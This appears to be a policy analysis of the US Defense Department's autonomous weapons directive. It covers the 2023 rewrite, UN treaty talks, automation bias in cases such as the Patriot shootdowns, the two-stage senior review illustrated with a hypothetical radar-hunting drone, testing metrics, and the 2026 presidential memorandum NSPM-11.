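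Human Rights Watch's main complaint about the 2023 text is that it doesn't make clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. The first criticism is right. The 2018 paper explains why the level should vary but doesn't identify a minimum, and a 2026 Senate defense bill used the same phrase for AI-planned attacks without defining it. The second criticism is somewhat overstated. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that the design, controls and training allow such judgment, and commanders and operators decide for each attack.

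The organization also objected that the Pentagon had deleted several uses of the word "control". At a briefing in January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official replied that this was for "technical accuracy", because people had kept asking what control meant and how it differed from judgment. That explanation doesn't fit all the deletions. One deleted phrase concerned "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning that someone hijacks the weapon, which has nothing to do with how much judgment an operator exercises. The 2023 text also still uses the word elsewhere, as when it says a semi-autonomous weapon may help find and track targets only if "operator control is retained" over choosing them.

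Horowitz objects that "meaningful human control" implies an unrealistic level of supervision, which many existing guided missiles don't meet, let alone unguided bombs. A soldier can't steer an artillery shell after firing it. The objection holds against a standard that requires someone to supervise the weapon until impact, but not everyone who wants human control means that. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three forms of control that had emerged in the Geneva talks. People can control the weapon's parameters, the environment in which they use it, or its behavior during use through an interface. The box and time window in the radar example are controls of this kind, although nobody is steering the drone.

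The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes a similar view. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its representative told governments in September 2026 that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The Red Cross would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as the radar, and exclude those that become military through their use or location, such as a house that soldiers have occupied. It also wants users to be able to limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, and how many attacks it makes.

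By that standard, the radar attack might be acceptable, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. They disagree mostly about minimum requirements. The Red Cross argues that its measures should apply to every autonomous weapon, with the details varying, whereas the United States wants commanders and weapons reviewers to decide what each case needs. Human Rights Watch said in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that it would accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as an alternative term, as long as a treaty explicitly prohibits weapons that inherently lack it.

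The argument for flexibility has some merit, because a single rule for both a ship under missile attack and a drone over a city would probably be too strict for the first or too loose for the second. But governments could write different minimums for different situations. The directive already does something similar. It exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they fire at equipment, but not if they fire at people.

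### The UN talks after November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In March 2026, more than 70 countries supported a binding standard of either human control or human judgment and control, according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care." It argued that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that fixed standards could hold back militaries whose enemies ignore them.

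Much of the final round of expert talks, which ended on September 4, was about word order. The chair proposed changing the draft's "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's representative welcomed the change because the old wording could suggest that someone must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Britain also supported it, because armed forces control their weapons through many measures besides a person at a console. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both nouns.

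Singapore's representative raised a more practical problem with a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. He or she pointed out that an air-defense weapon may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. This is a sound objection to requiring intervention in every case, but it has less force for a drone that circles for hours, because a working link would give people plenty of time to change their minds.

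The experts adopted their report by consensus. The chair told a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the agreed elements include a requirement for control and human judgment and measures for exercising them. The United States therefore did not block a text that used the word "control", though "human" now modified only "judgment". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final text had lost important paragraphs.

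The review conference in November had to decide what to do with this work. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating actual rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a binding agreement and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Joe Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference.

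The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise in which governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

This leaves the American standard unchanged. The United States opposes binding rules and can block them in this forum. Even if the talks produce an agreement in 2028, it may be voluntary.

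### Whether an operator's approval is real judgment

Both the directive and its critics rely on people to think before using force. Psychologists have long known that people tend to defer to machines, even when they have reason to doubt them. This tendency, called automation bias, can turn a human decision into a formality.

The best-known military cases involve the Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery, and the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was not responding. A British board of inquiry found that the American crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had concentrated on recognizing threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane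 as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

The crew that shot down the Tornado approved a machine's mistake, whereas the second crew seems to have misunderstood what its machine would do next. The directive's rules on displays directly address the second problem. The United States recommends training for the first. Its 2018 paper concludes from studies of the Patriot shootdowns that failures often come from operator error and that better training and adherence to procedures could prevent them.

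That is probably true, but blaming the Patriot's operators for trusting its software misses part of the problem. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Even a skeptical crew would have had only a minute to decide and no independent view of the target.

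Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias more systematically in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could revise their answers after advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

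People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected responses. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could lead them to rely too much on a weapon's AI by giving them confidence in it before they understand how it fails. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no pressure from a superior officer, so the experiment is better evidence that automation bias varies with knowledge than of how often a trained crew would make a fatal mistake.

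Workload may be a bigger problem than knowledge. The Lieber Institute article describes Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system that generated tens of thousands of possible human targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, and the system reportedly had an error rate of 10 percent. These figures come from anonymous Israeli officers who spoke to journalists, and Israel's military disputed their description of the system. If they are accurate, one person could approve about 180 targets an hour and would have to catch about 18 mistakes among them, with almost no time to investigate any.

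This evidence supports the American argument that a person who approves each strike may exercise little judgment. A commander who spends an hour planning one attack by an autonomous drone may think harder about it than an operator who clicks through 180 recommendations. Requiring a human in the loop would not fix this, and it might encourage people to treat the click as a sufficient safeguard. Planning does not guarantee careful judgment either, because a commander who draws the search box around a site that AI software recommended can defer to the machine just as easily.

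However, the same evidence exposes a weakness in the directive. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review because an operator selects their targets. If software proposes every target and a tired operator accepts nearly all of them, the software is in effect making the selection, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. The directive sets no minimum time for considering a target and no limit on how many targets one person may approve.

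The Pentagon could test for this during exercises by mixing false targets into the software's recommendations and counting how many the operators reject at realistic speed. The Lieber Institute article suggests related safeguards, including minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions. The directive requires a demonstration before fielding that a weapon's controls, procedures and training allow appropriate judgment, and that demonstration could include a test like this. But it is part of senior review, so it doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, where an operator's quick approval is most likely to replace judgment.

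## The senior review, step by step

Suppose the Air Force wants its own drone for hunting air-defense radars, similar to the Harpy. An AI model would compare the signals the drone picked up with recordings of enemy radars, and the drone would check each match with a camera before attacking. Nobody would approve individual attacks, and doing so would often be impossible because the drone would operate where the enemy jams radio links.

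The drone needs senior review because it selects its own targets and no exemption covers it. Under the 2023 text, the officials who review it before formal development look mostly at designs and plans, while those who review it before fielding need results, though not on every point.

### Who submits the drone and who decides

The head of the organization that wants the weapon, in this case the Secretary of the Air Force, must submit the request. The secretaries of the Army and Navy, the commander of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies have the same duty. The request goes to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that it was previously unclear where a service should go to start a review.

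The request must arrive before the decision to enter formal development, while changes are still fairly cheap. If the Air Force instead bought a finished drone from a foreign company, it might skip this stage. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon will develop and then field, which suggests that a ready-made weapon needs only the fielding review. The reviewers could then refuse the drone or restrict its use, but they would have little chance to influence its design.

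The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group prepares the case. Horowitz, who directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the 2023 text came out, told reporters that the group's job is to "put the paper package together" for senior leaders, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. It doesn't make the decision. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair, and its members represent:

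- the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment
- the Pentagon's General Counsel
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer
- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing
- four parts of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs' staff, which handle strategy, communications and cyber, force structure and resources, and legal advice.

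A service can also ask the group for advice before it submits anything. For example, the Air Force could learn that the lawyers will ask how the drone treats civilian weather radars, and fix any problem before the senior officials see it.

Three officials conduct the development review: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who is the country's second-ranking military officer. All three must approve, so any one of them can stop the drone unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review. The directive sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for settling disagreements. The officials would presumably take a serious dispute to the Deputy Secretary.

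### The development review

The officials must verify seven things about the drone.

The design must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment when they plan and use the weapon as the Air Force expects. So, along with presenting the drone, the Air Force has to explain who will plan the missions and what those people will know. For instance, the planning software might display known civilian radars in the search area and warn the commander about them. Scharre welcomes this approach because how forces use a weapon can affect its safety and lawfulness.

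The design must also meet the requirement that the weapon stay within its intended time and area, or else break off or get new input. A jammed drone can't get new input, so this one must be able to break off by itself. That requires a reliable clock and a way to determine its position even if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

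The officials next consider the risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The drone could mistake an airport radar for a military one, or correctly identify a military radar but endanger a family living beside it. The officials assess the drone's engineering together with the concept for using it, so the Air Force can address such risks through either or both. For example, it could add the camera check or plan to use the drone only over areas that scouts have recently surveyed. Under the directive, the officials judge the result against the intent of commanders and operators. The directive sets no maximum level of harm, though the law of war sets separate limits.

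The officials must also find that the design minimizes failures and their consequences, including by protecting against tampering and cyberattacks. If a drone came down intact, the enemy could study its signal library and learn which radars it recognizes. Altered software could be worse, since an attacker might add American radars to the target list.

The other three findings concern testing, AI and law. The Air Force must have plans to test how reliable the drone is under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. The tests must be more demanding when a mistaken attack or outside interference would do more damage. Because the drone uses AI, the Air Force also needs plans to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and its strategy for responsible AI. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary legal review.

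At this stage, the officials don't need proof that the drone works, which is reasonable because the Air Force hasn't finished designing it. But they can approve a drone whose safety depends on an AI model that engineers haven't trained yet.

### What the lawyers review

In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) separate three processes that people often call "review". The legal review determines whether forces could lawfully use a weapon. The senior review determines whether the weapon meets Pentagon policy, and testing establishes what it can do.

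Pentagon policy requires an authorized attorney to conduct a legal review of each weapon but leaves most of the procedure to the services. No single office handles all the reviews, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) explained in reply to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies conflict and arms control. The Judge Advocate General of the Air Force, the service's top uniformed lawyer, would normally be responsible for reviewing the radar-hunting drone. If the drone belonged to a program with extra secrecy rules, the Air Force's General Counsel would be responsible instead. For weapons in senior review, the services must also coordinate with the Defense Department's General Counsel.

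The written policy of reviewing whether weapons are lawful dates from 1974, but the practice is older. During the First World War, Army lawyers decided that new armor-piercing ammunition was lawful. According to an Army history that the Pentagon quoted, pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

Lawyers would check whether any treaty prohibits the drone and whether crews can direct it at military targets with enough accuracy. They can't fully answer the second question until testers know how often the drone confuses civilian and military radars, which is a good reason to review it once early and again later. Even a favorable final review means only that there are lawful ways to use the drone, not that any particular attack is lawful.

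The lawyers may also need to consider tactics, because sending 50 drones at once might create risks that sending one doesn't. In 2017 the Pentagon did not specifically require reviews of new "methods of warfare", but it said that an attorney reviewing a weapon would often consider any new method proposed for it.

### Testing between the reviews

After the first approval, the directive requires testers to look for unexpected behavior, attack the software repeatedly as an enemy hacker would, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. These duties apply regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon.

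The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives more detailed rules for testing with troops. One of its best rules requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that the company can't tune its model to the test. The hidden data must resemble real operations but also include unfamiliar examples. For the drone, these might be recordings of an enemy radar after its crew had changed the signal.

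The manual also requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. A hypothetical example shows why it matters where testers take these measurements. Suppose they run the drone's matching software on 100 enemy air-defense radars and 900 harmless radar sources, and the software would attack 95 of the enemy radars and five of the harmless sources. Its recall, the share of real targets it finds, is 95 percent. Its precision, the share of its attacks that are correct, is also 95 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all sources it classifies correctly, is 99 percent.

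Now suppose commanders send such drones over a region with 10 enemy radars and 990 harmless sources. If the software makes mistakes at the same rates, it would attack nine or ten enemy radars and five or six harmless sources. Precision would fall to about 63 percent, while accuracy would rise slightly. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy score would think the drones were doing better, even though more than a third of their attacks would be mistakes.

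The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples. The drone's signal matcher would probably be this kind of model. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until the Pentagon has more mature procedures for testing them. If the drone had learned its search tactics by flying millions of simulated missions, the directive would still require rigorous testing, but the manual wouldn't explain how to do it.

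The Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often vague, inconsistent or impossible to test, and that "black box" AI components may behave unpredictably in situations that testers haven't tried. It also notes that when no human is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user toward the designer, developer and tester. In this case there is no pilot to notice that the "enemy radar" is at a civilian airport, so someone has to anticipate that mistake before launch.

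The guidebook recommends involving testers while the service is still writing requirements, because engineers must build some testing features into the design. It acknowledges that testers have often had minimal early involvement in traditional programs. Officials at the development review could help by refusing to accept a test plan unless the drone records which signals it detected and why it chose one of them.

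### The fielding review

When the Air Force wants to give the drone to combat units, it must submit the drone for review again. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the other two reviewers stay the same. The second review also requires seven findings, but they are not exactly the same as the first seven.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
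|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrated with the weapon's capabilities, controls, tactics and training |
| Time and area limits | The design respects them | No separate finding |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and concept of use account for them | No separate finding |
| Safety and security | The design addresses failures | Protections and a monitoring system are in place |
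| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and have demonstrated fast reprogramming |
| Training and tactics | No separate finding | Available, periodically reviewed and in use |
| Controls and displays | No separate finding | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI principles | Plans are in place | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
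| Legal review | Preliminary review complete | Full review complete |

The clearest change is that the Air Force must now show that the finished drone, together with its controls, procedures and training, lets people use their judgment and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. At first it had only to describe a design that would allow human judgment. The Air Force could test the finished drone in an exercise by putting a civilian radar in the search area and seeing whether the commander notices it and moves the boundary.

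The Air Force must also have demonstrated that it can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The directive doesn't define "fast enough." If the drone begins to mistake a new model of ship's radar for a military one, a correction that takes six months may be useless, and it would be sensible to stop using the drone in the meantime.

The finding on testing requires tests that assess the drone's reliability and effectiveness, but it doesn't specify how good the results must be. The finding on AI principles is still mostly a promise about how the Air Force will deploy and use the drone.

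It is odd that the fielding review has no separate findings on time limits, area limits and non-targets. Scharre calls the development finding on non-targets an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. But only tests of a finished weapon can show how often it does so. The fielding officials can probably still examine the matter under other headings, since the directive's general policy requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon stays within its limits, and the lawyers have to consider civilians. It would be safer to require the officials to compare the early assumptions about time, area and non-targets with the test results.

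### Changes after approval

After the drone is fielded, the Air Force must still work with the Pentagon's testing officials to monitor it and identify when a change in its design or surroundings requires more tests. Under the 2024 manual, the program manager must set criteria for new tests in advance. Testers must also make it possible to detect "data drift", which happens when the signals in the field gradually stop resembling the ones used for training. They should support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the software.

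A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both stages of the senior review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval does not cover it.

Suppose the officials approved the drone for attacks on two types of radar in open desert. Adding better recordings of those two types probably wouldn't require a new review. Modifying the drone to attack communications trucks almost certainly would, because that changes its targets. Adapting it to attack radars in cities almost certainly would too. It's less clear whether replacing the AI model with a much larger one would require a review, because the drone might do the same job in a very different way.

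The rule applies to modified weapons, so it doesn't cover a change in enemy tactics alone. If the other side starts putting decoy transmitters on civilian roofs, the expected countermeasures have changed, but the Air Force hasn't modified the drone. The monitoring duty should then lead to more testing. Commanders must also use the drone only in ways consistent with its testing and approval, so they might have to ground it.

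"Substantially" is another undefined word, and it's especially hard to apply to machine learning. Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to training data can alter a model's behavior in significant, hard-to-interpret ways. A routine update could therefore matter more than a new engine. The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring that changes made after initial operational testing undergo appropriate testing to ensure that they haven't weakened critical safety features. If an update adds a new operating state, such as waiting for a silent radar to switch back on, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order tests of the drone in that state. But someone still has to decide when test results are different enough to send the drone back to the senior officials.

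### What approval leaves open

The directive sets no numerical standard for reliability. It requires only that the risk of unintended engagements be acceptable, and it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. Scharre expected this work to help answer how safe and reliable an autonomous weapon needs to be. The 2024 manual names measurements but no general passing score, and refers to performance levels that each program sets in its own requirements.

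The officials could require a maximum error rate for each weapon in each approved environment, such as no more than one attack for every 1,000 civilian radars the drone encounters. A single limit for all weapons would be a mistake, since an error rate that is tolerable far out at sea could be terrible in a city. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake. The Air Force couldn't fly that many realistic tests, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation, and its reliability would depend on how closely the simulated radars matched real ones.

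The officials who decide and the members of the working group all work for the Pentagon. Working group members must be federal employees or active-duty service members. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is somewhat independent of the services, approves operational test plans for major programs and others under the office's oversight. But the director doesn't vote on whether to approve the weapon, and a small program might not be under that oversight. The directive doesn't require anyone from another agency, or any outside scientist, to check the evidence.

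The directive also doesn't require the Pentagon to publish approvals, refusals or the reasons for them. Secrecy makes sense for the drone's signal library and its weaknesses, but the Pentagon could publish the number of decisions and a general account of how reviewers interpret terms like "substantially". The directive requires a written determination when a weapon is exempt, but it doesn't mention written reasons when the senior officials approve a weapon. Without written reasons, later reviewers may find it hard to tell what an earlier approval covered.

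Finally, in senior review the officials approve a type of weapon rather than each use of it. Once the drone is in service, a commander could launch 50 in one night without asking them, as long as the mission fits the approved targets, environment and tactics.

### Proposals to improve the review

Wood and Hamilton want review to run alongside development. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, which could consult them at any time. They argue that starting a review only when a weapon is ready for use leaves the military behind the technology, and that any defect the review finds then forces costly changes to every version built on the faulty one. They think the time pressure is greatest for the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

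This could help with the radar-hunting drone. An adviser might notice in the first month, long before the company built 20 prototypes, that the drone had no way to stop when it lost its position. But the directive already requires one review before formal development, so the criticism applies better to the long gap between the two approvals. The advice would also be voluntary, and the companies that need it most might not ask for it. An adviser who had helped design the drone shouldn't later judge it. Wood and Hamilton acknowledge that bureaucratic reform can't eliminate the basic difficulty of testing machine-learning systems quickly.

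Other proposals concern the tests themselves. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, recommends revising measurements as a program learns more, because technical scores may not match performance in operations. The precision example shows how the two can differ. CNAS also suggests adapting test safety rules to the different risks of uncrewed systems, which can crash without killing a pilot. That would let the Air Force try riskier tests and find more faults, as long as it kept bystanders away. Just Security's proposal for clearer definitions would mainly affect which weapons enter the review.

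The Senate Armed Services Committee took a stricter approach in its draft of the 2027 defense policy bill, finished in June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

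The repository is a good idea because reviewers of the next drone could learn from mistakes with this one. The record-keeping rule would help investigators too, though a drone that destroys itself on impact would have to transmit its records first, which is difficult under jamming. The supervision rule could cause more trouble. Read strictly, it might prohibit the radar-hunting drone, since no one can supervise it after it loses its link. Under a looser reading, a timer and an automatic shutdown might be enough. Congress would need to specify which reading it meant.

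The draft would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. In its budget request for the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

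## How the text was rewritten in 2023 and reopened in 2026

Under the 2012 directive, the Air Force's radar-hunting drone would also have needed approval twice, and the reviewers would have asked many of the same questions. But the directive didn't specify where to send the request, when "formal development" began or which later modifications needed a new review. The 2023 version settled those points. It also exempted more weapons and weakened some duties, though the Pentagon played down these changes in its public descriptions.

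The directive had barely changed before the 2023 rewrite. A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24.

### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

These are the main differences between the Department of Defense's 2012 text and its replacement:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
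| Reviewers before fielding | The same three | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman |
| Supervised defense of crewed bases and platforms | Exempt if the weapon is on the base or platform | Exempt even if a network links the weapon from elsewhere |
| Supervised defense of crewless vehicles | Needs review | Exempt |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on crewless platforms | Must not pick new targets after losing communications | No separate rule |
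| AI | Not mentioned | Five ethical principles and a responsible-AI strategy apply |
| Help with the process | None | Working group, flow chart and written determinations |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |

The reviewers changed mainly because the Pentagon reorganized its offices. Until 2018, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics reviewed weapons at both stages. The Pentagon then split that office in two, and the 2023 directive assigned one review to each new office. As a result, the official who approves a weapon's design no longer judges the finished product. This may bring a fresh view to the second review, but only the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman now take part in both and can remember what the service promised at the start.

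The 2012 text stated its exemptions as purposes for which weapons "may be used." A reader could easily mistake this for a complete list of permitted weapons, which probably contributed to the confusion about whether the directive banned the rest. The 2023 text instead lists weapons for which the senior review "is not required."

The drafters dropped the 2012 rule on lost communications, which referred to targets selected by "an authorized human operator." Neither version describes an operator as authorized anywhere else. The rule didn't explain who counted as authorized or require the weapon to check, so deleting it removed little practical protection. But it was the only clause that linked the choice of a target to the operator's authority, rather than to whoever was at the controls.

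The drafters also changed "human operator" to "operator" throughout. The meaning is the same, because both versions define an operator as a person. Scharre dismisses the concern that the new wording would let machines control other machines.

A change to the definition of "target selection" may matter more. The 2012 version defined it as "the determination" that forces would engage a target, and the 2023 version changed this to "the identification" of a target for engagement. Under the old wording, a company could have argued that its drone did not select targets, because a commander had already determined that forces would attack all enemy radars and the drone merely found them. The new wording makes that argument harder.

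The rules on testing became softer in 2023. Scharre describes "sufficient confidence" as a weaker requirement than "ensure", and Human Rights Watch counted six uses of the new phrase in the 2023 text and none in the old one. No test could fully meet the "ensure" standard, since no number of flights can guarantee that a drone will never attack an airport's radar. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. Human Rights Watch also objected to the change from "shall" to "will". An official replied that this only followed the Pentagon's style guide, which does tell drafters not to use "shall".

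The 2023 text more clearly loosened the rule on testing a weapon after it changes. The 2012 text required testing of every new operating state that an update gave a weapon. The 2023 text requires such tests "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. That lets the director skip tests of trivial changes, but it also makes the rule depend on an office that may lose much of its funding.

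Human Rights Watch raised a more technical concern about the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" people or things that operators had not meant to target, while the 2023 version refers to force "against" them. The organization feared that the new wording would exclude harm to civilian infrastructure near a legitimate target. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The fear seems overstated, because both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, but the new definition is slightly narrower. If an interceptor hits an incoming rocket and its debris wrecks a house, the 2012 wording arguably covers any such damage, while the 2023 wording covers it only if it was unacceptable.

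The 2023 text improved on one related point. Human Rights Watch criticized the deletion of the phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties, but the new text mostly replaced it with wording about such parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording is broader because it also covers, for example, an enemy who feeds a drone false navigation signals without taking control of it.

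The 2023 rewrite also changed the waiver clause. The 2012 text named all three reviewers as the people who could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review, and it expressly excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 text allows any one of the senior reviewers to ask and drops that exclusion, although other parts of the directive and other Pentagon policies still require the services to conduct legal reviews.

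### The AI principles

The 2012 text did not mention AI. By 2023 the Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI, but according to Scharre it was unclear how they related to the directive. The Department of Defense settled this by copying all five into the new text:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
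- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, and others can audit its methods and data.
- Reliable: the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department can detect unintended consequences and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

Some of these principles fit weapons better than others. "Reliable" has the most practical effect, because a program office must state what the AI is for before anyone can test it. "Equitable" more obviously suits hiring software, but it could also apply to a drone that mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones more often because its training data included few civilian vehicles from the region where it will fight.

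The 2023 text also requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology and data sources. Scharre connects this requirement to deep learning, which took off in 2012 and produces models whose reasoning is often hard to inspect. A separate Lawfare article credits the update with clearly distinguishing AI from autonomy, which the old version didn't do. The Harpy, for instance, is autonomous but needs no modern AI, so the AI principles might not affect it.

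The directive reproduces the principles but only refers to the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy. Officials could therefore change what the strategy requires of weapon designers without revising the directive.

### Competing readings of the rewrite

Horowitz, whose office led the update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. In a Department of Defense news story, another official called it "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz attributed the timing to the Pentagon's ten-year limit on directives. The Department of Defense's announcement also mentioned changes in the department and the world.

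Scharre saw a larger practical effect, because the new text added "the mechanics to actually execute these review processes." He inferred from the many procedural additions that people inside the department had been asking for such guidance.

The rewrite worried critics. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", because they would know which requirements they had to meet. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading.

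Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, focused on the exemption for defending crewless vehicles. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without anyone having sought senior approval for the cannon, even though the tanks have people inside. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," Kallenborn said. The example slightly overstates the problem, because the exemption requires an operator who can stop the cannon, and a robot that had wandered out of contact probably wouldn't qualify. But Kallenborn is right that almost any shot a robot fires in enemy territory could be described as self-defense.

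These readings conflict less than they seem to. A clear procedure helps a program that had stalled because nobody knew whom to ask, and it also catches a program that might once have reached the troops without anyone considering whether it needed review. Klare and Scharre agree that the process became easier to use and differ mostly over whether that is good. "Clarification" fairly describes the flow chart, the working group and the new definitions, but it understates the new exemptions, under which some weapons that once needed three senior approvals at each stage now need none.

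### What NSPM-11 ordered

President Trump reopened the directive on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security. Section 3(a) gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update. It also requires an annual review, a large change for a directive that went a decade before its first substantial revision. The stated purpose is to keep up with AI and to have the Pentagon deliberately adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities."

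The update must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also demands rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A strict version of that rule would be hard for the radar-hunting drone to meet, because nobody can monitor it while the enemy jams its radio. The memorandum never mentions "human judgment", the directive's central standard, so it doesn't require the Pentagon to keep or remove that phrase.

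The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control run "to accomplish a lawful objective." Because the chain consists of individuals, command software that assigns targets to drones could not be part of it. The memorandum does not define "operational authorities," which probably refers to the powers commanders receive for a particular operation, including those in the rules of engagement.

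It isn't clear how a weapon's designer should apply this. The drafters were probably thinking mostly of AI vendors, since earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or degrade a system the military depends on. For a weapon, that would mean no remote shutdown under the manufacturer's control and no software updates without the government's approval.

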